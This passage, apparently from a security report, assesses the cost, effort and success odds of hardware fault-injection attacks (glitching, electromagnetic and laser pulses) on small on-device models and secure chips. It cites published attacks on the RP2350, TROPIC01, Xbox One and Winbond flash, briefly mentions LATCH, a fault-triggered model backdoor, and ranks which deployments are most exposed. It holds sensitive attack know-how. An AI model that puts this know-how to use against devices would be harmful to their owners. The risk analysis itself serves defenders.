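Researchers have used this method to extract secret keys from protected areas of ARM and Intel processors. According to Delarea and Oren, all of these attacks need root privileges (full administrator rights over the operating system). The method is still useful to an attacker who has these rights, because the protected areas are designed to keep their contents secret even from an administrator.

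For most models on small devices, an attacker with root privileges does not need to inject a fault. On a camera, for example, the attacker can usually replace the model file or change the predicted label before the camera sends it. Voltage and frequency faults become relevant if the owner runs the model inside a protected area, where an administrator cannot directly read or overwrite it.

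## What must the attacker know, own and spend?

The times given above for work at the device assume that the attacker has already practised on a copy, which can take much longer than the attack itself. *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes an example from Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency. The target was a secure element, a chip designed to resist tampering. The team began on 23 December 2025 and first succeeded on 26 January 2026, almost five weeks later. After that, a complete attack took about an hour on average.

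The preparation might have taken longer on another chip, because much of this chip's design is public and its maker supplied samples on which the team could switch off the laser sensors.

### Practising on a copy

In profiling, the attacker uses a copy of the target hardware to find out where to place the coil, when to fire the pulse and how strong to make it. Testing every combination of 800 positions, 100 moments and 10 strengths would take 800,000 attempts, or more than nine days at one attempt per second. Researchers shorten the search by scanning coarsely first and then in finer steps around the positions where the pulse had an effect.

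The attacker can study a different device with the same chip as the target. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* assumes the attacker buys a development board, which is easier to study than a finished product because its user can load any program. Hommes and colleagues temporarily made their board output all the activations of one layer, and used a debugger to stop the processor and read its memory, so they could see exactly which byte a pulse had changed. The final attack didn't need this level of access.

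An attacker also needs to know what software the real target runs. If the maker has locked the firmware, the attacker can't copy it to the development board and has to reconstruct it from whatever is public.

### One study, many targets

Much of what an attacker needs to know about many small models is public. The developer of the flower classifier started from MobileNet weights that anyone can download. If the developer retrained only the last layer, an attacker already has nearly all the weights and can search them for bits that would do damage if flipped, without touching the device. If the training changed every layer, the public weights only approximate those on the device, and the attacker would have to test whether the same bits still matter.

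The software that runs the model is often public too. Hommes and colleagues used two open-source libraries, NNoM and ARM's CMSIS-NN. An attacker can read such a library to learn the order of the operations, and compile it to estimate how long each one takes. *The Weight of a Bit* adds that TensorFlow Lite plans its memory use in advance, which makes it a predictable target. Devices that ship with the same firmware also share the same memory plan.

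One study can then serve many devices. If the preparation takes P hours and each attack takes E hours, the average effort for n devices is

P / n + E

With 200 hours of preparation and one hour per attack, a single target takes 201 hours. The average time per target falls to 21 hours for ten targets and three hours for a hundred. It never falls below E, the hour spent on each attack, because someone still has to get to each device. An attacker with a remote software flaw doesn't have to do that, and may be able to reach a whole fleet from one computer.

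The calculation assumes that settings found on one chip work on the next. Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* supports this for one product, a wallet in the form of a bank card. After a long study of the chip, the team repeated its attack on a second and a third card in about two hours each, and reports a 100% success rate in its tests. These cards cannot receive firmware updates. On a camera that can, an update could shift the timing or the memory layout, and the attacker would have to repeat part of the study.

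### What the bench makes easy

Researchers usually set up their experiments so that a fault is easy to cause and observe. The most helpful part of the setup is probably the trigger signal, which they add to the target's own program to time the pulse. Suppose that only one 10-microsecond stretch of the flower classifier's 30 milliseconds is useful to the attacker. Without the trigger, a pulse at a random moment would hit that stretch once in 3,000 classifications. If a well-timed pulse works 13% of the time, the attacker would need about 23,000 attempts on average instead of eight.

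An attacker can measure the chip's power consumption instead of using the trigger, as some of the researchers described earlier did, but this requires more equipment and a connection to the board. Faults in stored weights depend less on timing. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, pulses did similar damage to a loaded model when the stick was idle.

The target is also easier to reach on a bench. Breier, Kučerák and Hou tested a memory chip on a bare board, and a computer could write to the chip and read it back after every pulse. Hommes and colleagues used an evaluation board with the microcontroller in plain view. In a product, the attacker may first have to get past a case, a seal or a metal shield, and other components may leave no room for the coil.

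Both teams moved the coil with a machine that could return to the same position. The points in the memory scan were about half a millimetre apart, and someone holding a coil by hand on a ladder could easily miss by more than that. A frame made to fit the camera's case would help, and an attacker with a copy of the camera could build one in advance.

Finally, researchers in a laboratory can make many attempts. To measure one success rate, Hommes and colleagues made over 800 attempts on each of 100 pictures, more than 80,000 in total. Their equipment cut the power and restarted the chip whenever it stopped responding. On an installed device, every crash might alert the owner. Some hardened chips also limit the number of attempts. The wallet cards stopped working permanently after roughly 256 events that Ledger Donjon interprets as detected disturbances, although the team found a way to make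 the cards last longer.

### What the equipment costs

Published prices for fault injection equipment range from less than the price of a video game to more than that of a house in some places. Liu and colleagues collected typical prices for each method, and other sources give the cost of particular set-ups.

| Equipment | Price |
|---|---|
| Voltage or clock glitching | $50 to $600 |
| Set-up used against older hardware wallets | About $100 |
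| Electromagnetic fault injection | $4,000 to over $10,000 |
| Laser fault injection | $500 to over $50,000 |
| Laser equipment for the TROPIC01 attack | Over €30,000 |
| Ledger Donjon's laser laboratory | About $250,000 |

The $100 figure comes from The Hacker News, a security news site, and is probably the most relevant to small models, because those older wallets kept their secrets on an ordinary microcontroller, the kind that also runs wake-word detectors and flower classifiers. Tropic Square's *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026) gives the €30,000 figure as the cost of owning specialised laser equipment. The attack that used the $250,000 laboratory also had to defeat a secure element, an expense the attacker avoids if the model runs on an unprotected chip.

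Breier, Kučerák and Hou built their electromagnetic bench from a commercial pulse generator and an Ender-3, a consumer 3D printer. They replaced the print head with the generator, so the printer moved the coil over the chip. They call the platform low-cost, but Liu and colleagues estimate that a pulse generator costs thousands of dollars, which is cheap compared with a laser laboratory but expensive for a hobbyist.

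Attackers who spend more on lasers mostly gain precision. Liu and colleagues write that the first laser experiments used a $30 second-hand flashgun and an $8 laser pointer to cause random faults. At the other extreme, researchers used a million-dollar X-ray beam to hit a single transistor.

Liu and colleagues also estimate success rates of 1.4% for glitching, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and almost 100% for lasers. These rates are a poor guide to what an attacker gets for the money, because each comes from a separate experiment with its own target and goal. Hommes and colleagues used far simpler equipment than a laser, and their voltage glitches succeeded almost every time in the convolution layers.

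Equipment may be the smaller part of the attacker's costs. At $100 an hour, 200 hours of preparation by a specialist would cost $20,000, several times the price of a basic electromagnetic set-up. The attacker also has to buy copies of the target and may break a few. Someone who works in a university or test laboratory could already have access to all the equipment, and Ledger Donjon considers even its $250,000 set-up well within the budget of such institutions.

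### Why researchers disagree about the cost

Huckelberry and colleagues write that fault attacks are often costly and highly invasive, and that they require extremely low-level knowledge of the device and "nation-state level tooling". Other researchers describe the same class of attack as cheap. *The Weight of a Bit* says electromagnetic fault injection does not need a sophisticated or expensive device, and Hommes and colleagues call both of their methods inexpensive. Ledger says the electromagnetic tool its laboratory built is cheap and easy to use. The company sells hardened wallets, so it benefits if customers take physical attacks seriously.

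The sources disagree partly about what to include. Huckelberry and colleagues describe glitches, lasers and electromagnetic pulses together, but their description best fits a laser attack on a hardened chip. The others mainly describe pulses and glitches, and they count the equipment but not the weeks of expert work. If only equipment is counted, the published prices contradict the claim about nation-states. Huckelberry and colleagues' claim about knowledge is better supported, since Hommes and colleagues had to study individual instructions to produce their most precise faults.

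Huckelberry and colleagues also rate fault injection 5.7 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale for the severity of security flaws. That is a medium score. For an attack that stays within one component, version 3.1 of the scale uses the formula

score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

and rounds the result up to one decimal place. C, I and A stand for the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Huckelberry and colleagues chose no harm to confidentiality (0) and high harm to the other two (0.56 each), so the first part is 5.18. The second part describes how easy the attack is. They chose physical access (AV = 0.2), high complexity (AC = 0.44), no need for a user account (PR = 0.85) and no action by the victim (UI = 0.85), which gives 0.52. The sum is 5.70.

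The formula does not include the price of the equipment. Attack complexity (AC) has only two levels, and rating the attack as easy would raise AC to 0.77 and the score to only 6.1. Tropic Square also gives the laser attack on its secure element a score of 5.7. The score therefore fits either view of the cost. The need for physical access affects the score more, since the same attack over the internet would score 7.4.

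CVSS base scores also don't account for where the device is or what it protects. Tropic Square says its customers may reduce the rating to low if they keep the device behind strict access controls, but should assess the risk more strictly if the device is exposed and protects something worth more than the attack costs. The owner of a small model has to adjust the score in the same way.

### The odds of getting a wrong answer

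Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When Hommes and colleagues aimed LATCH, their fault-triggered backdoor, at one chosen instruction, each attempt had a 13% chance of success. If attempts are independent, ten of them should succeed at least once 75% of the time, close to the 76% they measured. The first success should take 7.7 attempts on average, while they measured nine. With about 100 pictures, that difference is near the limit of what chance could explain.

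An attempt can also crash the device. In the 2025 experiment on the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, the rates were 21% for misclassifications and 32% for system errors. After any other injection, the attacker could simply try again. The chance that a wrong answer comes before a crash is

0.21 / (0.21 + 0.32) ≈ 40%

The percentages come from only 100 injections, so the true chance could plausibly be from about a quarter to a half. The attacker's odds also depend on how many crashes the owner will ignore. If the owner ignores two, the attacker has a 78% chance of getting a wrong answer before the third.

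The attack becomes much harder if the attacker needs three wrong answers in a row, as in the earlier example. The chance of succeeding on any given three pictures is p³. The average number of pictures until the first run of three successes is

(1/p³ − 1) / (1 − p)

The table applies these formulas to four of the success rates from LATCH. It assumes one attempt per picture and no lasting crashes.

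| Success per attempt (%) | At least one success in ten attempts (%) | Chance of success on any given three pictures | Average number of pictures until three successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 | 45 | 1 in 5,125 | 5,440 |
| 13.0 | 75 | 1 in 455 | 522 |
| 34.3 | 98 | 1 in 25 | 36 |
| 99.9 | Almost 100 | 99.7% | 3 |

If each attempt has a 13% chance of causing a wrong answer, an attacker who must cause three in a row on a camera that classifies ten pictures per second would need about 52 seconds of uninterrupted attempts on average. Requiring three in a row helps the defender most when the device is also likely to crash. At the Intel stick's rates, the chance of three wrong answers in a row before the first crash is only about 2.3%, compared with 40% for a single wrong answer.

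All these numbers assume that attempts are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that in the field. Suppose an attacker places the coil well on half of the visits, when each attempt has a 26% chance of success, and badly on the other half, when no attempt can succeed. The average success rate is still 13%, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts during a visit drops from 75% to 48%. More attempts in the same visit hardly help because they can't correct a badly placed coil. However, the chance of succeeding on all of any three given pictures in a visit becomes four times higher, because the successes cluster in the good visits.

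The assumption fails completely for lasting faults. In the 2026 test of the Intel stick, for example, some pulses ruined the model until the researchers reloaded it. One such fault is usually enough to produce three wrong answers in a row, so a device that compares consecutive pictures would be much better protected against brief faults than against damaged weights. If the device also requires all three answers to match, the attack would succeed only if the damaged model made the same mistake each time.

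### How the smartcard industry measures effort

Smartcard evaluators describe what an attack requires in more detail than CVSS does with its two complexity levels. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), a guide from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, covers time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the target and access to it. PSA Certified (2024), a certification scheme for chips in connected devices, uses the same five factors.

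Evaluators give points for each factor. They score the work of finding the attack, called identification, separately from the work of repeating it, called exploitation. Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) explains the distinction with the example of an attacker who uses a script someone else has published. The evaluators then add the two scores, and a higher total means a harder attack.

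GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation from an industry standards body, lists the rating for each range of totals. A product with 15 points or fewer gets no rating. A total of 16 to 20 means it resists attackers with basic potential, 21 to 24 enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 moderate, and 31 or more high. If the easiest attack an evaluator can find scores 22, for example, the product reaches only the enhanced-basic level.

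The table below uses the same factors to compare LATCH on a bench with LATCH against a camera at a gate. Its entries are judgements in words because an official score would need a tested attack, and nobody has demonstrated this one in the field. The last row comes from ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices*, a related guide that also considers the attacker's window of opportunity.

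| Factor | Bench: identification | Bench: exploitation | Camera: identification | Camera: exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Repeated scans of the chip | A median of six attempts | Probably weeks or months | Minutes, after reaching the camera |
| Expertise | Expert | Modest, once the settings are known | Expert | Practice with the equipment |
| Knowledge | Full source code and model | The same | The chip, library and compiler settings the maker will use | The firmware version now installed |
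| Access | An evaluation board | The same board | Several identical cameras, and a way to supply the tampered model | The one camera at the gate |
| Equipment | Commercial test equipment and a motorised stage | The same | Similar, plus a way to find the timing | A portable pulse generator and a frame to hold the coil |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | Until someone notices |

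Identification is harder for the camera mainly because the attacker doesn't control its software. Exploitation is harder on almost every factor. The attacker has to carry the equipment, work without a trigger signal and succeed before anyone intervenes.

A combined score describes the effort of the first attack fairly well but overstates it for the hundredth camera in an identical fleet, because the identification is already done. The score also understates the difference between a smartcard and a camera if the evaluator ignores the window of opportunity. A thief can attack a stolen card in a laboratory, but the attacker has to cause the camera's error at the gate, while in front of it.

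## Would an attacker choose this over an easier route?

An attacker who reaches the camera at the gate with a coil and a pulse generator could cover the lens instead. That takes seconds, requires no knowledge of the chip and works on any make of camera. Attackers can achieve most goals by a similarly easy route, so fault injection makes sense mainly where the easier routes fail.

| Attacker's goal | Simpler route | When a fault may still be worth the effort |
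|---|---|---|
| Stop the device | Cut the power or break it | The owner would investigate a cut cable but not a crash |
| Get past a camera | Cover the lens or wear a disguise | The camera raises an alarm when something blocks its view |
| Cause a false sensor reading | Warm, shake or unplug the sensor | The sensor is sealed inside a machine |
| Control many devices | Break in over the network or tamper with an update | The devices are offline or well secured |
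| Copy a model | Query it, or read an unprotected memory chip | The chip locks its memory and the answers reveal too little |
| Obtain a secret key | Trick an employee or break into a company server | The key exists only inside the chip |

An attacker can't reach an offline camera over a network, but one close enough to hold a coil over it can usually cover or unplug it instead. Injecting a fault is better only if the owner would notice the camera being covered or unplugged, and a device with an alarm for a blocked lens may also have one for an opened case.

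A transient fault in an activation has the advantage of leaving no changed file. If an attacker replaces the model instead, an investigator can detect the change by comparing the file with the original. A fault attack may still leave other evidence, such as a series of crashes in the log. If the camera stores its video, the recording will also show the attacker walking past, because the fault changes only the label.

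Fault injection has the clearest advantage when the attacker wants a secret locked inside a chip, because the attacker can then work on a bench, away from the owner.

### Using a fault to get past a lock

Many microcontrollers protect their firmware with secure boot and a debug lock. Secure boot checks the firmware's digital signature whenever the chip starts and refuses to run software the maker has not signed. A debug lock disables the connection that developers use to read the chip's memory and stop its processor. Both protections depend on the chip making a decision correctly or keeping a setting intact, and a fault can change the decision or the setting.

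An attacker often gains more from defeating a chip's lock than from disturbing the model. The lock may depend on a single comparison, and defeating it may expose keys as well as the model's weights, or let the attacker install other software. The damage can extend beyond the chip. Muench, Cullen and colleagues point out in *Security through Transparency* that larger systems often rely on a microcontroller as their root of trust, the part on which the security of everything else depends.

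A very low success rate is also less of a problem here, because a machine can restart a chip all night. If an attempt takes t seconds and succeeds with probability p, the first success takes t / p seconds on average. With one success in 10,000 attempts and five seconds per restart, that is about 14 hours, which is longer than anyone could hold a coil against a camera at a gate.

### Attacks on real products in 2026

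None of the 2026 attacks described here targeted a machine learning model, but they show how much work it takes to get past the protections on real chips. Ledger Donjon used lasers against the TROPIC01 secure element, the Tangem wallet card and the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller. Its *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes the RP2350 attack. Security researcher Markus Gaasedelen attacked Microsoft's Xbox One with voltage glitches, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) describes a voltage glitch attack on Winbond flash memory.

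| Product | What the fault achieved | Reported effort | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2350 | Reopened a permanently disabled debug connection, so the team could read a secret | A laser laboratory and destructive preparation | The attacker must have the chip and open it |
| TROPIC01 | Ran modified firmware | About an hour, after almost five weeks of preparation | The modified firmware needs a new fault at every start |
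| Tangem card | Set a new password without the old one | About two hours per card, after a long study | The attacker must cut the card open |
| Xbox One | Ran unsigned code from the first stage of start-up | About one success in 10,000 attempts, after up to millions of tuning runs | Affects early versions of the console |
| Winbond flash | Revealed a key that authenticates a security counter | About a second, with known settings | The attacker needs access to the flash chip and its connections |

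The RP2350 is the closest of these products to the chips that run small models, and it ran the diabetes decision tree in the *BarkBeetle* experiment. Raspberry Pi invited researchers to attack it in a public challenge in 2024, and Muench and colleagues describe five ways to break its secure boot using voltage, electromagnetic and laser faults. *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (courk, 2025) describes breaking secure boot with a single laser fault from a self-built platform. Raspberry Pi then released a revised chip that addressed several of the findings.

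Ledger Donjon tested the revised chip with its glitch detectors at maximum sensitivity. Laser pulses at two nearby positions restored debug access, and the team then read a 128-bit secret from permanent memory. The earlier attacks included voltage glitches that worked despite the chip's countermeasures, so Hackaday's claim that the detectors block traditional glitches is too broad.

A published attack can still be hard to repeat. Bits and Bytes Security's *Reproducing the RP2350 OTP Power Glitch Attack* (2026) describes an attempt to copy one winning entry from the challenge. The attempt involved cutting a trace on the circuit board and ran into several pitfalls.

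An attacker may be able to read even a secret in permanent memory without injecting a fault. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes a method that reads the RP2350's memory cells directly with a beam instrument. An attacker could rent the instrument and a qualified operator for $400 to $600 an hour, and one chip takes several days. Three eight-hour days would cost $9,600 to $14,400, far less than buying a laser laboratory. However, the method showed only whether at least one of two neighbouring bits was set, so the attacker would still have to work out the individual bits.

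### Reading a secret once and keeping control

The TROPIC01 attack shows why stealing from a chip is easier than keeping control of it. The attack required one fault to install modified firmware and another to start it. Tropic Square's *Potential Bypass of Firmware Verification by Laser Fault Injection* (2026) explains that the modified firmware stays in the chip's memory but will not start again without a further fault. An attacker who wanted an installed device to keep running that firmware would have to return with the laser after every restart.

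An attack that reads a secret has to succeed only once. The modified firmware could read the user's stored data and private keys. If a camera kept the key to an encrypted model in such a chip, one successful attack in a laboratory could expose the model permanently.

One part of the TROPIC01, which releases a stored secret only in response to the correct input and limits the number of attempts, took longer to break. Ledger Donjon spent a month trying to bypass it from the modified firmware and failed. Tropic Square then found a weakness in its own design and told the team that one existed, and the team broke the protection too. A month of failed attempts by experts was therefore poor evidence that the protection was sound. Tropic Square is withholding the details until spring 2027 and expects a hardened chip by the end of 2026.

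As a stopgap, Tropic Square proposed disabling the mode in which the chip accepts new firmware. Ledger Donjon bypassed this with an additional fault that worked almost 90% of the time. The team reports that this longer attack was slower than the original but still consistently took less than an hour. It had reported an average of about an hour for the original, so the two times probably come from different set-ups. Disabling the mode made little difference to an attacker who already had the laser and the settings.

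The Xbox One attack required two voltage glitches during the same start-up. Each worked about 1% of the time, which gives a combined rate of

0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

Finding suitable settings took far longer than using them. A million tuning runs would take 58 days at five seconds per restart. Semiconductor Engineering's article promotes fault testing and reports Gaasedelen's talk secondhand, so the figures are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

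The reward for attacking the Xbox One was control over all the software on the console. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) reports that the attack also gives access to the security processor, which lets the attacker decrypt games and firmware. Microsoft cannot fix the flaw with an update because the affected code is built into the chip. A model on a similarly protected device would be exposed in the same way, and the maker would have to replace the hardware to fix it.

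### The same goal without a fault

Werling and colleagues' work on Winbond flash found routes to the same goal with and without a fault, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The goal was to guess the PIN that protects a Windows computer. The computer counts wrong guesses and makes the user wait after too many, so an attacker has to stop the count from rising.

The computer stores this count in encrypted form on a flash chip. An attacker can't read or edit the count, but could copy the memory while the count is low and write the old copy back later. To prevent this, some flash chips contain a second counter that can only go up. The computer compares it with the stored data at start-up and rejects an old copy. The flash chip signs its replies with a secret key, so a forged reply should fail the check.

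The voltage glitch made Winbond's chip reveal that key. Werling and colleagues then removed the chip from an Intel laptop and placed a small circuit board between the two. The board, built around a microcontroller that costs about $5, sent correctly signed replies with whatever counter value they chose. The laptop created the key from the same input at every start, so they needed to extract it only once.

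On an AMD laptop, the attack needed neither the glitch nor the key. The laptop sent the flash chip an instruction to increase its counter but did not check that the counter had increased, so the board only had to block the instruction. Two AMD desktop computers had flash without this kind of counter, so writing an old copy of the memory back to the chip was enough.

The table shows the longest time needed to try every PIN. On average, an attacker would find a random PIN in half that time.

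| PIN | Method demonstrated | With normal waiting times | After resetting the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows sign-in, 4 digits | Blocked instruction, no fault | 69 days | 40 hours |
| Disk encryption, 6 digits | Key obtained with a glitch | 19 years | 20 days |

The disk attack was faster because Windows allows more guesses per restart at that prompt, not because the glitch worked better. The normal times assume one guess every ten minutes, as Microsoft documents. Some of the laptops imposed a two-hour wait between guesses, which would extend the 19 years to 228 without slowing the attack.

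An attacker with one of these AMD computers would have no reason to inject a fault. On the Intel laptop, the fault was useful because the simplest route, restoring an old copy, did not work. AMD could fix the unchecked instruction with new firmware, while Winbond would have to change its chip. As of the paper's latest version, neither had committed to a fix. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* adds that computer makers would have to release AMD's fix for each machine, and many are probably too old to receive it. The easier route may therefore stay open for years.

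This attack has limited relevance to unattended field devices, which normally have to start without anyone typing a PIN. It matters more for a maintenance engineer's laptop, which may hold the model and the passwords for a whole site.

### What a thief could expect to earn

Tangem's main objection to the laser attack on its cards is economic. The Hacker News reports that nothing on a card reveals its owner or balance, so a thief can't tell whether it controls $50 or $50 million. Suppose a stolen card controls $700 on average and each attack costs $200 in labour. The thief would need 500 cards to recover the price of Ledger Donjon's $250,000 laboratory. The attack makes more sense if the thief already knows that a particular card is valuable, especially if they can use someone else's laboratory.

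Someone stealing a model has a better idea of what they will get, because they can buy the product and test how well it works before deciding whether the model is worth copying. They also need only one success, because every device with the same firmware contains the same weights. The theft is worthwhile if it costs less than licensing the model, copying it through queries or training a new one. A model trained on years of recordings of faults in expensive turbines could be a good target, but the flower classifier would be a poor one because it was built from public weights and a few thousand pictures.

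The secret keys on a device can be worth more to an attacker than the model. If every camera in a product line uses the same key to log in to the maker's server, an attacker who extracts it from one camera on a bench can impersonate all of them over the network. If each camera has its own key, the attacker can impersonate only the one they opened.

Stealing the key that signs firmware would be worse still, but a well-designed device does not contain it. Tropic Square keeps its private signing key offline. Its TROPIC01 chip holds only the public key needed to check signatures, so opening one does not let an attacker sign firmware for other chips.

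### What companies know about real attacks

Nilov, writing for Tangem in *Our Response to Ledger Donjon's Latest Report*, says there are no known real-world losses from laser attacks on any hardware wallet. Tropic Square has seen no active exploitation of the flaw in its chip, according to the Czech news site Lupa.cz. Both companies benefit from reassuring their customers, and neither statement concerns machine learning models.

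The companies might also not know that an attack has happened. The damage to a Tangem card is obvious, but a thief has no reason to give the card back. The owner would see only that the money was gone.

Nilov argues that simpler threats, such as exposed recovery phrases and fraudulent apps, cause the losses that matter. That is plausible, but his main figure is an estimate that owners have lost more than 1.6 million bitcoin through mismanagement, which can include forgotten passwords and lost devices. The estimate therefore doesn't show how much thieves took by easier methods.

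Attackers have used fault injection outside the laboratory when they had the device to themselves. Pay-television pirates did so in the early 2000s, and Jacobs, in *Hacker unveils exploit that cracks the "unbreakable" Xbox One*, recalls the Reset Glitch Hack that compromised the earlier Xbox 360. Someone who wants to copy a model or remove a licence restriction from a camera they have bought has the same access, unlike someone who wants to fool another person's camera.

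The attacks on models described in earlier sections were experiments by researchers on hardware they controlled. A lack of reports from the field could mean that attackers rarely use faults because they have easier options, or that owners mistake the attacks for ordinary malfunctions. A sensor that restarts once or a camera that mislabels one person is unlikely to prompt a forensic investigation, and by the time anyone looked, the memory could be correct again.

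The two explanations can both be partly true. Suppose that owners recognise and report one attack in 50. The chance that n attacks produce no report is then

0.98ⁿ

The chance that no attack would be reported is 82% for ten attacks, so a lack of reports would hardly count against a few isolated cases. For 200 attacks, the chance is only 2%, so a lack of reports would make widespread use unlikely. This depends on the assumed reporting rate, which could be much lower because an operator of critical infrastructure may replace a faulty sensor without examining it, or find an attack and keep it confidential.

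## Which deployments are most exposed?

Field reports are too scarce to show which devices attackers choose, so a ranking of deployments has to start from the devices and their surroundings. Published threat lists cover only part of this. In *The EMB3D Threat Model for Embedded Devices*, Hahn, Cyprus and colleagues (2024) match threats to a device's hardware and software but deliberately leave out its place in a network and the job it does. An attacker can reach a vibration sensor beside a public footpath far more easily than the same sensor in a guarded turbine hall, even though a pulse would disturb the chip equally well in either place.

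### Five criteria

| Question | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| How long can a stranger be alone with the device? | Seconds, in view of staff | Hours, with nobody nearby |
| What can a single wrong output cause? | A wrong entry in a log | An action that is hard to reverse |
| Does another sensor, a rule or a person check the output? | Yes, before anything happens | No |
| Does an attacker gain by attacking a device they own? | No | Yes, for as long as they own it |
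| How soon would someone notice tampering? | Within minutes | After months, or never |

An attack is more likely when the attacker has time alone with the device, when the device's owner would gain from the attack, and when the attack would take long to discover. These three factors make up the device's exposure. The consequence depends on what a wrong output causes and whether anything checks that output. It helps to judge exposure and consequence separately, because a device can score high on one and low on the other.

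A check helps only if the attacker can't defeat it with the same fault. A second camera on another pole is a good check on the first, but a second model on the same chip may fail under the same pulse.

### Where small models are in use

Smart meters are numerous and easy for the public to reach. The United States has about 119 million, which make up 72% of its electricity meters, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *AMI 2.0* (2026). The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Meter Statistics in Great Britain* (2025) counts more than 40 million smart and advanced meters in British homes and small businesses.

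Most of these meters probably don't run a trained model. St. John explains in *Can AI chips make the grid smarter?* that manufacturers gave the earlier American meters chips that handle a preset list of tasks and cost little enough to install by the million. Utilidata, a grid technology company, has since adapted a more capable Nvidia chip for use in meters and in devices that attach to them. It wants utilities to use the chip to coordinate home batteries and car chargers, sometimes without waiting for a control room. The first projects cover selected parts of the grid.

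The US Department of Energy's *CX-030487* (2024) describes a similar plan for chips on meter collars (adapters that fit between a meter and its socket), which would use the data for real-time decisions. DISTRIBUTECH's *National Grid’s AMI 2.0 roll-out* (2025), an announcement for a session sponsored by a software vendor, mentions a planned pilot to identify electric-car charging. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) went further in *On-Device Training of PV Power Forecasting Models in a Smart Meter*, training models on the meter itself to predict solar power.

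A fault in any of these models would normally leave the customer's bill unchanged. An electricity meter calculates energy with ordinary arithmetic, by adding up many small products of voltage v, current i and time Δt:

E = Σ v × i × Δt

A wrong forecast might cause one home's battery to charge at a bad time, which would hardly affect the grid. An attacker would have to visit thousands of homes to misdirect thousands of batteries with physical faults.

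There is less evidence about the other deployments. The uses mentioned earlier, such as wearable health monitors, industrial sensors, field cameras and self-driving cars, come from research papers rather than operators' records. Hahn and colleagues list oil, gas, water, medical equipment and drones among the industries that depend on embedded devices, but this does not show how many of those devices run a trained model. Many roadside cameras and pipeline sensors only send their data to a central computer, so there is no model on site to attack.

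The table below therefore covers only devices that run a model locally, ordered from most to least exposed. The entries are judgements about a typical device in each group.

| Deployment | Time alone with the device | Effect of one wrong output | Check on the output | Gain from attacking one's own device | Tampering noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart meters and grid-edge sensors | Unlimited for the customer | Small, limited to one home | The supplier's comparison with past use | A lower bill, if the model affects it | After months or never |
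| Remote pipeline and water monitors | Hours | A missed leak or a needless call-out | Often flow or pressure readings elsewhere | Little | At the next inspection |
| Roadside and trackside cameras | Minutes, perhaps longer at night | A wrong count, or a wrong warning to traffic | Sometimes another sensor or an operator | Little | Quickly if someone watches the picture |
| Vehicles and drones | Hours when parked, unlimited for the owner | Possibly an injury within seconds | Other sensors, and a driver if there is one | A copied model or a removed restriction | When the vehicle behaves oddly |
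| Consumer smart-home devices | Little in someone else's home, unlimited for a buyer | Usually a nuisance, but worse for a door lock | The resident, if at home | A copied model or a removed restriction | Quickly in daily use, never on a bought copy |
| Wearable and medical devices | Little, unless lost or under repair | From a wrong step count to a missed warning | Symptoms, a clinician or a second measurement | Usually none | Depends on how often someone checks the readings |
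| Equipment inside fenced plants and substations | Almost none for outsiders, hours for some contractors | Possibly expensive damage | Staff and often separate protection | Little | At the next inspection |

Remote monitors and cameras rank near the top because they sit unattended outdoors, where a stranger can reach them without entering anyone's property or vehicle. Monitors rank above cameras because fewer people pass them. The order in the middle is less certain because exposure depends on where each device is. For example, a drone left in a shed overnight is more exposed than a camera above a busy junction, and a wearable in a repair shop is more exposed than one on a wrist.

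This ranking is based on reasoning from the five criteria, not on counts of incidents. A confirmed attack on an installed device would count for more than any argument about access. Meters would drop towards the middle if their models never affected payments or theft detection. Plant equipment would rise if operators moved the same sensors to unfenced pumping stations, or if investigators found that contractors often tampered with them.

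For smart-home devices, the ranking also depends on how well the maker has locked the chip. Huckelberry and colleagues cite researchers who extracted memory from three Amazon products and several devices from Google, LG, Samsung and Asus, either through connections left for developers or by reading the storage chip directly. If one of these routes is open, a buyer who wants the model doesn't need to inject a fault.

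### When the owner is the attacker

A customer may want their meter to read falsely, yet security plans often assume that the person who has a device wants it to work. The customer has the meter at home all year, can open its case in private and doesn't have to explain being there. The supplier, who would lose money from a false reading, may be many miles away. Remote operation makes tampering easier because, as Idaho National Laboratory notes, technicians no longer have to visit the meter except for installation and physical maintenance.

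Energy theft shows how strong the motive is. Great Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem (2025), estimates that gas and electricity worth £457 million to £760 million are stolen there each year, adding about £27 to each customer's annual bill. Many people evidently accept considerable danger to save on energy, since tampering leads to one death every ten days on average, from causes including electric shocks, fires and gas leaks.

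Few of them expect to be caught, which Ofgem attributes to difficult investigations and rare prosecutions. Some criminal groups sell tampering as a service, and social media posts explain how to avoid detection. A suspected customer could switch suppliers, which in practice ended the first supplier's investigation. In June 2025, Ofgem approved a police unit that can follow a case from one supplier to the next.

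Suppliers confirmed 16,581 energy thefts in 2022/23, or 40% of a target of 41,000, according to Ofgem's *Open letter on Energy Theft* (2023). The true number is unknown, but Stay Energy Safe, a service for reporting energy theft, received 13,795 reports in 2025 and estimates that up to 250,000 cases a year go unreported. If that estimate is right, most tampering lasts until the thief moves or stops.

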